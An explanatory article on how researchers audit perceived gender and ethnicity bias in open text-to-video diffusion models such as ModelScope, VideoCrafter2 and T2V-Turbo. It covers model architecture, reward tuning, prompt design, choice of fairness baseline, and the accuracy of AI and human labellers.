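# Gender and ethnicity bias in open text-to-video diffusion models such as ModelScope, VideoCrafter2 and T2V-Turbo

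## The models and what counts as bias in their videos

A text-to-video model generates a short video from a written prompt. ModelScope, VideoCrafter2 and T2V-Turbo are three such models from 2023 and 2024. All three are open, meaning their makers published the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model generates), so anyone with a large enough graphics card can run them.

Many prompts mention a person without describing one. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) audited four text-to-video diffusion models with a framework called VideoBiasEval. One of its test prompts begins "A person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen" and goes on to describe the warm light and the smell of vanilla, but it doesn't specify the person's gender or ethnicity. The model still has to show someone with a face, build and skin tone, so it fills in what the prompt left open.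 In the paper's sample videos, VideoCrafter2 and T2V-Turbo both produced a figure labeled "man" and "White". When the prompt named a Southeast Asian person instead, T2V-Turbo produced a woman.

A single video is weak evidence of bias, because the next run may show someone of a different gender or ethnicity. If hundreds of runs keep showing the same sort of person, the model has a default. Bias audits are attempts to measure that default.

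### How a prompt becomes a video

These models all use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until pictures remain. ModelScope, a fairly typical case, has three parts and about 1.7 billion parameters (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023, *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report*).

The text encoder converts the prompt into up to 77 vectors, one for each word or word fragment. ModelScope takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The vectors for "person" may therefore already partly reflect the pictures that usually appeared with that word.

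The denoising network then works on a compressed version of the video, called a latent. A separate compression network shrinks each frame from 256 by 256 pixels to a 32 by 32 grid, and the denoiser processes 16 frames together. In training, Wang and colleagues added noise to the latents of real videos, at strengths set by a scale of 1,000 steps. They trained the network to predict that noise from the noisy latent, the text vectors and the step number, minimizing the average squared difference between the predicted and added noise. To generate a video, the sampler starts from pure noise and uses the network's prediction to remove some of it, repeating this 50 times by default. The compression network then expands the clean latent into frames.

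No part of this chain has a setting for gender or ethnicity. The figure forms as the model removes the noise, with coarse structure appearing first and detail later. The starting noise differs from run to run, so one prompt can yield different people. A number called the seed determines that noise, and an auditor who keeps the seed, weights and settings can regenerate the same video.

One further ingredient, classifier-free guidance, may matter a good deal for bias. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the two predictions. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, write the combination as

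$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+\omega)\,\epsilon(z,c,t) - \omega\,\epsilon(z,\varnothing,t)$$

where $z$ is the noisy latent, $c$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt, $t$ the step and $\omega$ the guidance scale. At $\omega = 0$ only the prediction with the prompt counts. Larger values push the video further away from what the network would generate without a prompt, which usually makes it fit the text better.

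Guidance can also exaggerate an existing imbalance. In idealised form, the formula amounts to sampling from a distribution proportional to $p(x|c)^{1+\omega}/p(x)^{\omega}$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that women make up half of the people a model would generate with no prompt and 60% of those it would generate for a baking prompt without guidance, and that the two cases are otherwise identical. At $\omega = 5$, the lowest value Li and colleagues used in training T2V-Turbo, odds of 3 to 2 become $(3/2)^6$, or about 11 to 1, so the share of women rises from 60% to about 92%. Real samplers follow the ideal only loosely, so the example shows the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size in any actual model.

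### Two families of models

ModelScope and VideoCrafter2 are base models, meaning video models that have not been tuned on human preferences. Other researchers then built new models on both, and some of ModelScope's developers also built on ModelScope.

| Model | Date and makers | Built on | Text encoder | Training data at this stage | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | August 2023, Alibaba | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | WebVid-10M videos, LAION2B-en images | none |
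| InstructVideo | December 2023, Zhejiang University, Alibaba and others | ModelScope | as ModelScope | WebVid-10M clips of 45 animal species | HPSv2 |
| VideoCrafter2 | January 2024, Tencent AI Lab | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | WebVid-10M videos, LAION-COCO images, then about 4 million Midjourney images | none |
| VCM-VC2 | May 2024, UC Santa Barbara, Google, Waterloo | VideoCrafter2 | as VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M videos | none |
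| T2V-Turbo (VC2) | May 2024, same team | VideoCrafter2 | as VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M videos | HPSv2.1, InternVideo2 |
| T2V-Turbo (MS) | May 2024, same team | ModelScope | as ModelScope | WebVid-10M videos | HPSv2.1, ViCLIP |

Stable Diffusion is an open text-to-image model. The ModelScope and VideoCrafter2 teams both started from version 2.1, added layers that handle motion, and continued training. WebVid-10M contains about ten million short clips with text descriptions from stock footage sites, and the two LAION collections contain captioned images from the web. If ModelScope and VideoCrafter2 show the same skew, both may have gotten it from Stable Diffusion or the stock footage, so the result is weaker evidence about video models in general than the same skew in two unrelated models would be.

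VideoCrafter2 has a training source of its own, JourneyDB, a collection of pictures from the commercial image generator Midjourney. The model adapts the design of an earlier Tencent model, including its CLIP text encoder, described in *VideoCrafter1* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2023). The earlier model was also trained on ten million high-resolution videos. In *VideoCrafter2*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to do without such videos. They first trained all the layers on WebVid-10M and LAION-COCO, then retrained only the spatial layers, which govern how a single frame looks, on JourneyDB. This improved the picture quality a lot. It also means that the last data to shape how a person looks in VideoCrafter2 were another generator's pictures, which an auditor who inspects only the stock footage would miss. The term "base model" is also slightly inexact here because, although no reward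 model was involved, the team picked those pictures for their looks and their unusual combinations of subjects.

InstructVideo is ModelScope with reward tuning added. Reward tuning uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices between images to score how pleasing an image is and how well it fits its prompt. InstructVideo's reward model, HPSv2, learned from 430,000 pairs of images. In *InstructVideo*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took clips from ModelScope's own training data, added some noise to them and had ModelScope remove it. HPSv2 scored four frames from each result, with frames near the middle of the clip counting most, and the training procedure adjusted the model's weights to raise the score. If a reward model gives higher scores to pictures of one kind of person, this procedure will push the video model toward generating that kind of person, even if nobody intended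 it. However, InstructVideo's tuning prompts described animals, such as cats, bees and mountain goats, so any change in the people it generates is a side effect.

Consistency distillation is instead meant to speed up generation. It trains a student model to make a video in four to eight steps, where its teacher takes 50. The student learns to predict the same finished latent in one step from either of two points on a denoising path, one noisier than the other. VCM-VC2 is VideoCrafter2 distilled this way without any reward. T2V-Turbo adds rewards to the same training. HPSv2.1 scores six random frames from each one-step prediction, a second model scores the whole clip, and the loss falls as either score rises. On VBench, a benchmark of video quality and fit to the prompt, VideoCrafter2 scored 80.44. Distillation alone lowered that to 73.97 in VCM-VC2, while T2V-Turbo, distilled with the rewards,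 scored 81.01.

For an audit, the awkward consequence is that T2V-Turbo differs from VideoCrafter2 in two ways at once. A different mix of people in its videos could come from the rewards or from the distillation. Comparing T2V-Turbo with VCM-VC2 removes most of that doubt, and Cai and colleagues use VCM-VC2 as the starting point for their own tuning experiments. (Jiachen Li, the first author of *T2V-Turbo*, is also an author of the audit.)

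The sources disagree about which reward models were used for the version of T2V-Turbo built on VideoCrafter2. Cai and colleagues list three, including ViCLIP. Li and colleagues, who made T2V-Turbo and are the better authority, assign ViCLIP to the version built on ModelScope and report it for VideoCrafter2 only as a side experiment. Neither ViCLIP nor InternVideo2 learned from human preferences. Both are general models for relating video to text, which Li and colleagues used because they knew of no public video model of human preference. HPSv2.1 is the only reward model in T2V-Turbo in the usual sense of a model trained on human preferences. Like HPSv2, it started out as CLIP, and the model that encodes the prompt is a relative, so a skew in CLIP could affect both how the prompt is encoded and how the pictures are scored.

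### Three things called bias

The figures in these videos have no gender or ethnicity of their own, so an auditor can record only perceived gender and perceived ethnicity, the labels that a human or a model assigns to a figure from its appearance. In VideoBiasEval, three vision-language models, which are AI models that answer questions about images, assign the labels. They choose between "man" and "woman" and among seven ethnicity labels: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Cai and colleagues call these categories "socially constructed" and do not present them as exhaustive. A figure that a viewer might see as non-binary or of mixed descent has no matching label, so the models assign it whichever one they rate closest.

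Given such labels, "bias" can mean who appears when a prompt mentions "a person" without giving gender or ethnicity. VideoBiasEval uses these person-only prompts to measure ethnicity.

Bias can also refer to which gender appears when the prompt names an ethnicity, as in "an East Asian person". VideoBiasEval measures gender with these prompts. A model can have either bias without the other. For example, it could show all seven ethnic groups equally often for person-only prompts but still generate a man nearly every time the prompt asks for a Latino person.

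People also often call a video biased when it ties a group to certain roles, or to being good or bad. Counting faces can miss this kind of bias. For example, half the figures in a set of office videos could be women, all of them taking notes while a man talks. Cai and colleagues criticise earlier image benchmarks because tallies of separate images can hide a tendency to put men in authority and women in supporting roles. Their own test only partly addresses this problem. It varies 42 verbs, including bake, lift, sweep, pray and shout, so it can show whether women appear more often for baking than for lifting. But none of the verbs names an occupation or rank, or calls for a hero or villain, so a model could get a low bias score and still produce many stereotyped videos.

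### Why auditors use open models

Downloaded weights stay the same, so other researchers can repeat the tests by Cai and colleagues, who ran every prompt ten times per model with different seeds and identical settings. A company can replace the model behind a web service at any time, and then nobody can repeat an audit of the old one. Cai and colleagues could also search WebVid-10M for the people in it and retrain VCM-VC2 with one reward model after another, which no outsider can do with a closed service.

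A less obvious reason is that some services expand a user's prompt before the video model receives it. When Chen and colleagues put VideoCrafter1 on a public Discord channel, they included an optional "prompt extension" to enrich users' prompts. If a rewriter turns "a person" into "a young woman in a flowered apron", the audit measures the rewriter's bias, and the auditor may never find out. A model run on the auditor's own machine without such an add-on receives the prompt as written.

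These models are not fully open. The training data for HPSv2.1 is unreleased, and VideoCrafter2's last four million training images came from Midjourney, a closed product.

These models are also old by the standards of the field. ModelScope generates 16 small frames. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), which summarises a November 2026 ranking based on blind votes by human viewers, gives 15 to 30 seconds as the standard clip length and puts at least one open-weights model in the top three. Recent open releases include Lightricks' LTX-2.5, which generates scenes of several shots in one pass (gen-ai.news, *LTX-2.5*, 2026), and Pika-H3-Flex, a six-step model with sound (gen-ai.news, *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face*, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported on 26 November that MAGI-2, from the start-up Sand.ai, had taken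 first place in a ranking of image-to-video models (*顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一*, 2026). MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters, about 280 times as many as ModelScope, and Sand.ai plans to release the weights. The company also mentioned switching off "prompt enhancement" for one demonstration, so an auditor of the newer models would have to check whether prompts are being rewritten, even where the weights are public.

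Bias findings about ModelScope or VideoCrafter2 cannot be applied to these systems without new measurements. The question also changes for some of them, such as the image-to-video model Pika-H3-Flex, which starts from a picture. If the picture already shows the baker, the user has chosen who appears, and the model's defaults can appear only in the people it adds.

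## Writing the prompts and choosing a standard of comparison

Auditing a text-to-video model begins with choosing what to write in the prompts and what mix of people to treat as unbiased. Either choice can change the result for the same model.

Prompts vary widely across five audits. Cai and colleagues wrote VideoBiasEval's prompts about everyday actions. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extension of the VBench quality benchmark, uses prompts for portraits. *FAIRT2V* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2026), a method for reducing bias in the open model Open-Sora, uses prompts for people at work. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a broad benchmark of trustworthiness, contains over a thousand prompts, some about hiring and lending. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's commercial model with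 prompts for little more than a face on a gray background.

| Audit | Wording | Prompts | Videos per prompt | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoBiasEval | "A/An [actor] is [verb]-ing [context]" | 42 person-only, 294 with an ethnicity | 10 | equal shares |
| VBench++ | "The portrait of ..." | 90 | 10 | equal shares |
| FAIRT2V | "A/An {occupation} is working" | 4 | 60 (100 in a first analysis) | half women, half men |
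| VMDT | requests for one person's face | 564 on stereotypes, 480 on decisions, 138 on history | 4 | equal shares, except for history |
| VEAT | "A video of the face of a/an ... on a gray background" | 17 occupations, 7 awards | 30 | equal association, then US job and prize statistics |

### Actions, jobs and decisions

Cai and colleagues wrote one context for each of VideoBiasEval's 42 verbs, so prompts for the same verb differ only in the actor. The actor is "person" in one prompt and a phrase such as "East Asian person" in the others, one for each of the seven ethnic groups. If a model usually shows "an Indian person" sweeping as a woman and "a Latino person" sweeping as a man, the difference must come from the ethnicity words or chance. They also fixed the full list of prompts in advance, whereas a language model writing prompts during the test could have added different details for different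 groups.

Cai and colleagues chose verbs that are easy to recognize in a short clip and that earlier studies of word statistics, image captions and image generators had linked to a particular gender or ethnic group. This makes the list good at exposing stereotypes, but it isn't a fair sample of daily life. Roughly a third of the verbs are sporting or strenuous, such as kick, pitch, row and lift, while only six are household tasks (bake, clean, cook, shop, sweep and wash). A model that shows men kicking and women sweeping could get a male-leaning average just because the list has more sporting and strenuous verbs than household ones. Averages are easier to compare between models tested on the same list.

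Cai and colleagues score gender only on prompts that name an ethnicity, because the models mostly show White people when the prompt names none, and a gender score from those prompts would mainly reflect White figures. However, their average gender score gives seven ethnicities equal weight, while most users probably don't name an ethnicity in their prompts.

VideoBiasEval lists four gender terms (man, woman, person and non-binary person), but only "person" appears in the video prompts. Cai and colleagues combined all four terms with 42 verbs and seven ethnicities to write 1,176 prompts, which they used to generate still images for testing reward models. The audit therefore gives no evidence about how a video model depicts someone the prompt calls non-binary.

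Occupations are the more traditional subject. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, counted 32 papers on gender bias in image models, 23 of which were about jobs. One reason to use jobs is that governments publish figures on who does them, while nobody keeps comparable figures on actions such as staring or coughing. Zhong and colleagues used only CEO, doctor, nurse and teacher, which they picked because real employment in these jobs is known to be lopsided. That suits a test of a debiasing method, which needs some bias to remove, but four hand-picked jobs can't show how skewed a model is in general. VBench++ is broader, with 15 prompts each on occupation, location, emotion, appearance, behavior and clothing, following HEIM, an earlier image benchmark.

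VMDT's stereotype prompts cover an even wider range, including 62 occupations, 13 levels of education, 33 health conditions, 74 activities, 98 flattering traits such as honesty, and people who are good or bad with technology. Potter and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt.

Their decision-making prompts are odder. They typically describe a recruiter choosing between a male and a female candidate, and end with the instruction "Frame only the face of the person hired as the [occupation]." There are 320 prompts for hiring, 96 for university admissions and 64 for loans. These counts are consistent with a design in which every pair of groups appears in both orders, a sensible precaution in case a model tends to depict whichever group comes first.

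It is less clear what such a prompt measures. The words for both groups influence the picture, rather than acting as options for the video model to compare. If "female" influences the picture more than "male", a woman will appear whatever the job. The results may therefore reflect which word has more influence, rather than any link between, say, engineers and men.

(Potter and colleagues give 1,086 as the total for VMDT, but the parts in their appendix add up to 1,182. The difference is exactly the 96 admissions prompts, so the stated total probably leaves them out.)

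### What else the wording gives away

Cai and colleagues describe their person-only prompts as free of contextual and identity cues, but the baking prompt seems to contain both. Its cookies, vanilla and cozy kitchen suggest a home in North America or Europe, and perhaps a woman, even though the prompt refers only to "a person". "Pitch" has a similar problem if the context is a baseball field.

How much this matters depends on the comparison. It matters least when the setting stays the same, as when two models are given the same kitchen prompt or two prompts about baking differ only in ethnicity. A comparison of baking with lifting is weaker because the setting changes along with the verb. Claims about absolute levels are weakest, since the scenery may be part of the reason if nearly everyone in the videos is White. Running the 42 verbs again without the context would give an idea of how much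 the setting contributes.

Sun and colleagues found that adding the word "working" to their prompts made Sora's videos more strongly associated with men. Every FAIRT2V prompt contains that word. The effect may not carry over from Sora to Open-Sora, which is a different model, but we can't assume the template is neutral.

Huang and colleagues intended the prompts in VBench++ to be agnostic about gender and skin tone, but one prompt describes "a person wearing yoga clothes". If a model responds by showing women, the videos reveal a stereotype worth knowing about. The result becomes misleading if an auditor averages it with those from 89 other prompts and treats the average as the model's general default.

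VEAT's gray background removes the kitchen, the office and the baseball field, but not clothing. Sun and colleagues measured whether videos of an occupation looked more like a reference set of men or of women. Doctors came out close to neutral, although human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos. The likely cause was work clothes, which the plain reference videos lacked. When the researchers compared the doctors with "male doctor" and "female doctor" videos instead, they found a strong association with men. Counting men and women directly avoids this problem, though a labeller may still treat a white coat as a hint about gender.

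VideoBiasEval also uses only one wording per verb. Its ten seeds show how the outcome varies with the starting noise, but not how it would vary with a change to the prompt, such as replacing cookies with bread. VMDT's paired wordings partly address this, though five or ten wordings would be better.

All five audits use English templates, which Sun and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. A Spanish or German prompt often can't name a doctor without choosing a grammatical gender, so the "neutral" prompt may not exist in the same form in those languages. Image researchers have made some progress on this, including a set of prompts in ten languages that Wan and colleagues describe.

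Sun and colleagues concede that few users want a face on a gray background. They therefore wrote 30 richer prompts, five for each of four occupations and two awards, such as a librarian sliding a book back into place or an airline pilot eating lunch. Human raters mostly saw the same leanings as in the plain videos. That is reassuring, but the check covered only five videos per category, and the researchers chose the scenes. In its audit of Sora, WIRED mixed job titles with very short prompts such as "A person walking", which may be closer to casual use. Some image audits have drawn on DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users. With these, auditors can better measure what people will actually see, but the prompts vary in so many ways at once that it is hard to trace a skew to a particular word.

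### Breadth against depth

Generating video is slow, which limits how many videos an audit can use. Huang and colleagues kept their prompt sets small because some models needed 90 seconds or more per clip. At 90 seconds each, the 900 videos for VBench++'s bias test take almost a full day on one machine. VideoBiasEval needs 3,360 videos per model: 420 from the person-only prompts and 420 for each of the seven ethnicities.

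FAIRT2V generates 60 to 100 videos for each of four jobs. VMDT covers more occupations but generates only eight videos for each, four from each wording. VideoBiasEval falls between them, with ten videos per prompt. Ten videos give little information about any one verb, since one more woman raises the share of women by ten percentage points, but pooling all the verbs gives a more useful estimate.

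### Which mix of people would be unbiased?

An auditor needs a standard of comparison to measure bias from a count of men and women. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of research on image generators, separates studies that aim for equal shares from those that use outside figures such as employment or census data. Wan and colleagues found that most image studies used some form of equal shares, though a few compared the pictures with real-world statistics or the model's training data.

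In an invented example, a model generates 100 videos of "a doctor", of which 40 show women and 70 show White people. Sun and colleagues collected the 2024 US job figures used below, and the training-data figures come from Cai and colleagues' analysis of the WebVid-10M stock footage.

| Standard | Women expected | Verdict on 40 | White people expected | Verdict on 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 10 too few | 14% (one of seven groups) | 56 too many |
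| US doctors | 36.7% | 3 too many | 70.4% | almost exact |
| World population | about 50% | 10 too few | well under half | far too many |
| WebVid-10M | about 55% | 15 too few | about 39% | 31 too many |

Depending on the standard of comparison, the same hundred videos show too few women or slightly too many, and far too many White people or no excess. The table's comparisons are also inexact. The WebVid figures are averages over the 42 verbs and don't describe doctors in particular. US job statistics count Hispanic origin separately from race, so their "White" category includes many people whom VideoBiasEval would label Latino.

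Comparing a model's output with its training data can show whether the model exaggerates imbalances in that data, which helps in finding causes, but matching a skewed dataset is hardly a sign of fairness. Comparing the output with job statistics shows whether the people depicted in each profession resemble the real workforce. Those statistics depend on the country and year, and using them as a target builds in any past exclusion from a profession.

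Sun and colleagues used job statistics more loosely, asking whether occupations with more men in reality were also those that Sora associated more with men. This correlation can be strong even when the model's gender proportions are far from the real ones. Women make up 14.5% of US engineers and 86.8% of nurses. A model could rank these two occupations correctly without ever showing a female engineer or a male nurse.

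Cai and colleagues chose equal shares as the standard, but they call it only a "diagnostic benchmark" and acknowledge that real proportions may differ between verbs, regions and cultures. Since the prompt gives no gender, a consistent skew toward one gender must come from the model or from the rest of the wording. Equal shares also give all 42 verbs the same baseline and require no outside data, which would be hard to find for verbs such as "stare" or "kneel".

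This works for detecting a default, but Cai and colleagues also treat distance from zero as a measure of how far a model has absorbed gender stereotypes, and write that shifts toward balance "indicate improvement". Yet a model that reproduced real proportions exactly would also score away from zero for most jobs, and whether that counts as stereotyping is disputed. Elsewhere they call equitable representation a "context-dependent normative decision" and urge developers to consult the communities affected. That seems right, so a move toward zero isn't automatically progress.

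Equal shares are also not entirely neutral, because they depend on how the auditor divides people up, and none of the divisions in these benchmarks is obviously correct. VideoBiasEval has seven ethnic groups, so its target for White people is about 14%. VMDT has four (White, Black, East or Southeast Asian, and South Asian), so its target is 25%. A model that showed White people in 20% of its videos would overrepresent them under VideoBiasEval but underrepresent them under VMDT. VBench++ sorts skin tones into three bands and expects a third in each.

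For some prompts, hardly anyone would defend equal shares. VMDT has 138 history prompts covering 45 groups, such as the American Founding Fathers, and for these Potter and colleagues count a figure of the wrong gender or race as an error. They cite the backlash against Google's Gemini, whose image generator had produced Black Founding Fathers and a female pope. Other prompts fall somewhere between these and a prompt about "a doctor", which leaves the mix open. Examples are a doctor in a Victorian hospital and a person praying in a building that the context makes recognizably Japanese.

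Whatever the standard, an auditor also has to decide how large a gap to accept. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* criticizes most studies that use real-world figures for treating any gap as a failure. It cites one exception, which allowed a margin of five percentage points and found only 8 of 43 occupations that close to US workforce figures. A ten-point margin would presumably have let more pass. Publishing the raw counts for each prompt largely avoids this problem, because readers can then apply their own target or margin.

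## Labelling the gender and ethnicity of generated people

Measuring bias requires labelling the gender and ethnicity of the people in the generated videos. VideoBiasEval uses thousands of videos per model, which is a lot for a small research team to label by hand, so auditors mostly use other AI models to do it. Any mistakes those models make affect the bias scores.

### From a video to a label

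Cai and colleagues take 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, because fewer frames made the labels unstable. Three vision-language models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B) label each frame separately. Each model's most common label across the 16 frames becomes its label for the video, and a majority vote among the three models decides the final label.

Voting in two rounds hides a lot of uncertainty. Suppose both Qwen models label a figure White in nine frames and Latino in seven, while InternVL2.5 answers Latino in all 16. The final label is White, with 18 of the 48 votes, and it looks the same in the results as a White label with all 48.

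Cai and colleagues used three models because single models were often unstable or reported attributes that weren't there. Majority voting helps most when the models make unrelated mistakes. If each model mislabels gender in 5% of videos, independently of the others, at least two will be wrong in about 0.7% of videos. But two of the three are successive versions of Qwen, and they outvote InternVL2.5 whenever they share a mistake. With seven ethnicity labels, the three models can also all disagree, which leaves no majority.

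In VBench++, Huang and colleagues use the RetinaFace detector to find and crop the face in each frame. BLIP2, a model that relates images to text, compares the crop with the words "male" and "female", and the closer match gives the gender. CLIP then classifies the skin tone. The labels from all the frames determine the label for the video.

Zhong and colleagues instead give Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the frames of a clip together and ask it to label the clip as containing a female, a male or both, or as "unknown". They reason that people leave the shot and come back, so a model given the whole sequence should track them better than one given single frames. Human annotators then label the videos as well.

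VEAT's automatic step measures how strongly each video is associated with men or women, without labelling the people in it. Sun and colleagues use CLIP to turn 20 frames of each five-second video into vectors, then average them to measure this association. Human raters provided the counts. The gap between the association scores and the counts that appeared for doctors also appeared for engineers and software developers.

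| Audit | What the labeller examines | Labeller | Possible labels | If several people appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 16 separate frames | three vision-language models | man, woman; seven ethnic groups | label describes the main character |
| Huang and colleagues | cropped faces | BLIP2 (gender), CLIP (skin tone) | male, female; three skin-tone bands | frames with several faces don't count |
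| Zhong and colleagues | frames of the clip together | Gemini 2.5 Flash, then humans | female, male, both, unknown | "both" adds one to each gender |
| Sun and colleagues | average of 20 frames | CLIP, then humans | degree of association; human labels | prompts ask for a single face |

### Skin tone and ethnicity

VBench++ is the only one of these audits to use skin tone instead of ethnicity. CLIP sorts each face into one of the six classes on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Huang and colleagues then merge neighboring classes into three bands to make the classification more reliable.

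Skin tone is visible, whereas a labeller can only guess at ethnicity. But apparent skin tone depends on the lighting, and the same generated face may look olive in a warm kitchen and fair beside a window. Sorting skin tones into three bands also hides differences that matter to an audit of ethnicity. Many East Asian and White people have similar skin tones, so a model could replace half its White figures with East Asian ones and get much the same skin-tone score. Latino or Indian figures could fall into all three bands.

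VBench++ and VideoBiasEval both tested ModelScope and VideoCrafter2, but they measured different things. Matching results would therefore only weakly confirm each other, and differing results could both be correct.

### What the human checks tested

Cai and colleagues had three researchers with experience of bias analysis check 400 videos.

| Measure | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Videos where the models matched the human majority | 99.0% | 83.3% |
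| Correlation between models and humans | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The match rates are the easiest to interpret. The models' labels differed from the human majority's in about four videos for gender and about 67 for ethnicity. The correlation for ethnicity is harder to interpret because it requires assigning numbers to groups that have no natural order.

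Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more. Cai and colleagues present both as agreement among the annotators, but Cohen's kappa seems to compare the models with the human majority. On that reading, the match rates and the mix of people in the sample imply kappas of about 0.93 for gender and 0.78 for ethnicity, close to the published 0.91 and 0.78.

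The correction for chance matters for gender because about 92% of the figures in the sample were men, so a labeller that always answered "man" would have matched the humans that often. The models did much better, but the sample contained only around 31 women. If all four mismatches were women whom the models labelled as men, the models missed more than a tenth of them.

There are two larger problems with the ethnicity check. The annotators' task was to verify whether a video showed the attribute in its prompt. Someone who knows that the prompt asked for a Middle Eastern person only has to decide whether the figure could pass for one, which is easier than choosing among seven groups without a hint. Person-only prompts have no such attribute to verify. (The gender check is puzzling for the same reason, since none of the audit's video prompts names a gender.)

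The other problem is that the validation sample was much more ethnically varied than the person-only videos used for VideoBiasEval's ethnicity scores. Two videos drawn at random from the sample had a 74.5% chance of showing different ethnic groups, about what four equally common groups would give. For person-only videos from the four audited models, the chance was between about 3% and 13%. The sample therefore probably came largely from prompts that named an ethnicity, where the generator had been told to make it visible. The check provides much less evidence about the ethnicity labels on person-only videos.

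Cai and colleagues also tested whether the mismatches affected their scores. Leaving them out raised the gender score from 0.846 to 0.863 and the chance of drawing two different groups from 74.5% to 76.1%. This is reassuring for averages over this sample, but less so for person-only videos, where a few wrong labels could double a small group's count or reduce it to zero.

They attribute many of the ethnicity mismatches to faces that appear for only a few frames, which the models detect and people sometimes miss. This may be true of single frames, but it is a weak explanation when the label is set by a majority vote across frames. If a face is visible in three of 16 frames, the label depends mostly on the other 13.

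Zhong and colleagues' results allow a second comparison of machine and human labels. Their score runs from 0 for an even gender split to about 0.216 when only one gender appears. Open-Sora's videos of CEOs scored 0.135 with Gemini's labels and 0.216 with human ones. So the annotators saw the same gender in every video, while Gemini's labels give a split of about 94 to 6. The difference could come from Gemini answering "both" for three or four of the 60 videos, since it was asked who the video contained and the annotators were asked about the primary subject.

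Gemini's labels and human labels differed more for teachers after the researchers applied FairImagen, an existing debiasing method. The scores were 0.082 with Gemini's labels and 0.007 with human ones, equivalent to about 87% and 62% of one gender. People in the background can explain only part of this gap, so Gemini probably misread some teachers or marked many as unknown. The choice of labeller can therefore change how well a debiasing method appears to work.

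VBench++ used a less direct human check, in which annotators compared two groups of ten videos and chose the less biased one. This tests whether the benchmark ranks models as people would, but a labeller could misread many faces and still get the ranking right.

Human annotators also disagree sometimes. Three annotators reviewed 100 still images that Cai and colleagues had generated for a different test. They were unanimous on 77, and at least two of them confirmed the intended attributes in 97. Sun and colleagues' raters agreed perfectly on gender in the more detailed scenes, but their kappa for race was 0.83. Human labels are the best available standard for perceived ethnicity, though a different group of annotators might label the same people differently.

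### Where labellers go wrong

VideoBiasEval's prompts describe people rowing, climbing, skating and fishing, so the figure may be small or facing away. A head that takes up a tenth of the height of a 256-pixel-high ModelScope frame is about 26 pixels tall. VBench++ can't classify a frame if it detects no face, but VideoBiasEval's labellers still have to choose an answer, and may rely on hair, clothes or setting. If a labeller guesses "woman" because the figure is in a kitchen, the audit will attribute the labeller's stereotype to the video model.

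Adding an "unknown" option would help, but labellers may not choose it often enough. Potter and colleagues asked 19 video question-answering models, including InternVL2.5-8B, about things that weren't in the videos. For example, they changed a question about an elderly man watching a pigeon to ask about a young boy. The correct answer was always "Not applicable to the video", but the models chose it only 32.7% of the time on average. The researchers had selected questions that three weaker models got wrong, so the figure exaggerates the problem in ordinary use. It still suggests that a labeller may name a gender or ethnicity on little evidence. Newer labellers would probably read small faces better, but they still couldn't label a person from a face that isn't in the video.

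When a scene contains several people, the auditor must decide whom to label. VBench++ discards frames with more than one face, which avoids mistaking a patient for the nurse but may remove most of the evidence for jobs that people usually do around others. Zhong and colleagues' rule keeps those videos but can hide bias. If every clip showed a male CEO with a female assistant behind him, Gemini could answer "both" each time, and the result would be perfect gender balance. VideoBiasEval labels the main character, which seems closest to what an audit is meant to measure, although labellers that judge each frame separately might pick different people as the camera moves.

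Some ethnicity labels are also hard to apply to any face. East Asian and Southeast Asian people overlap a great deal in appearance, and a generated figure has no birthplace or family history to check. "Latino" is even harder to apply, because Latin Americans include people of European, Indigenous, African and Asian descent. A labeller can only judge whether a figure fits a particular idea of how a Latino person looks. It will probably label a light-skinned figure White, even if it would accept the same face as Latino in a video whose prompt used that word. Low counts of Latino figures in person-only videos therefore partly reflect the labeller's expectations of how Latino people look.

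Labellers and video models may also have learned from similar pictures. The clearest overlap is CLIP, which encodes prompts for ModelScope and VideoCrafter2 and classifies skin tone in VBench++. VideoBiasEval uses three other models as labellers, but they also learned from large collections of images and text and could have picked up the same stereotypes. Cai and colleagues used the same three labellers on the human-preference datasets behind the reward models, so a consistent labelling error would appear in both the datasets and the videos and could look like a bias passed from one to the other.

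### Why rare groups suffer most

Even a fairly accurate labeller can badly miscount a small group. Suppose human viewers would see a Middle Eastern person in 1% of 10,000 videos, and the labeller makes 5% errors in both directions:

| Human viewers see | Labelled Middle Eastern | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern person | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Person from another group | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
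| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The measured share of Middle Eastern people is 5.9%, almost six times the real share, and 84% of the people labelled Middle Eastern are mislabelled. These errors hardly affect the labeller's overall accuracy, which is still 95%.

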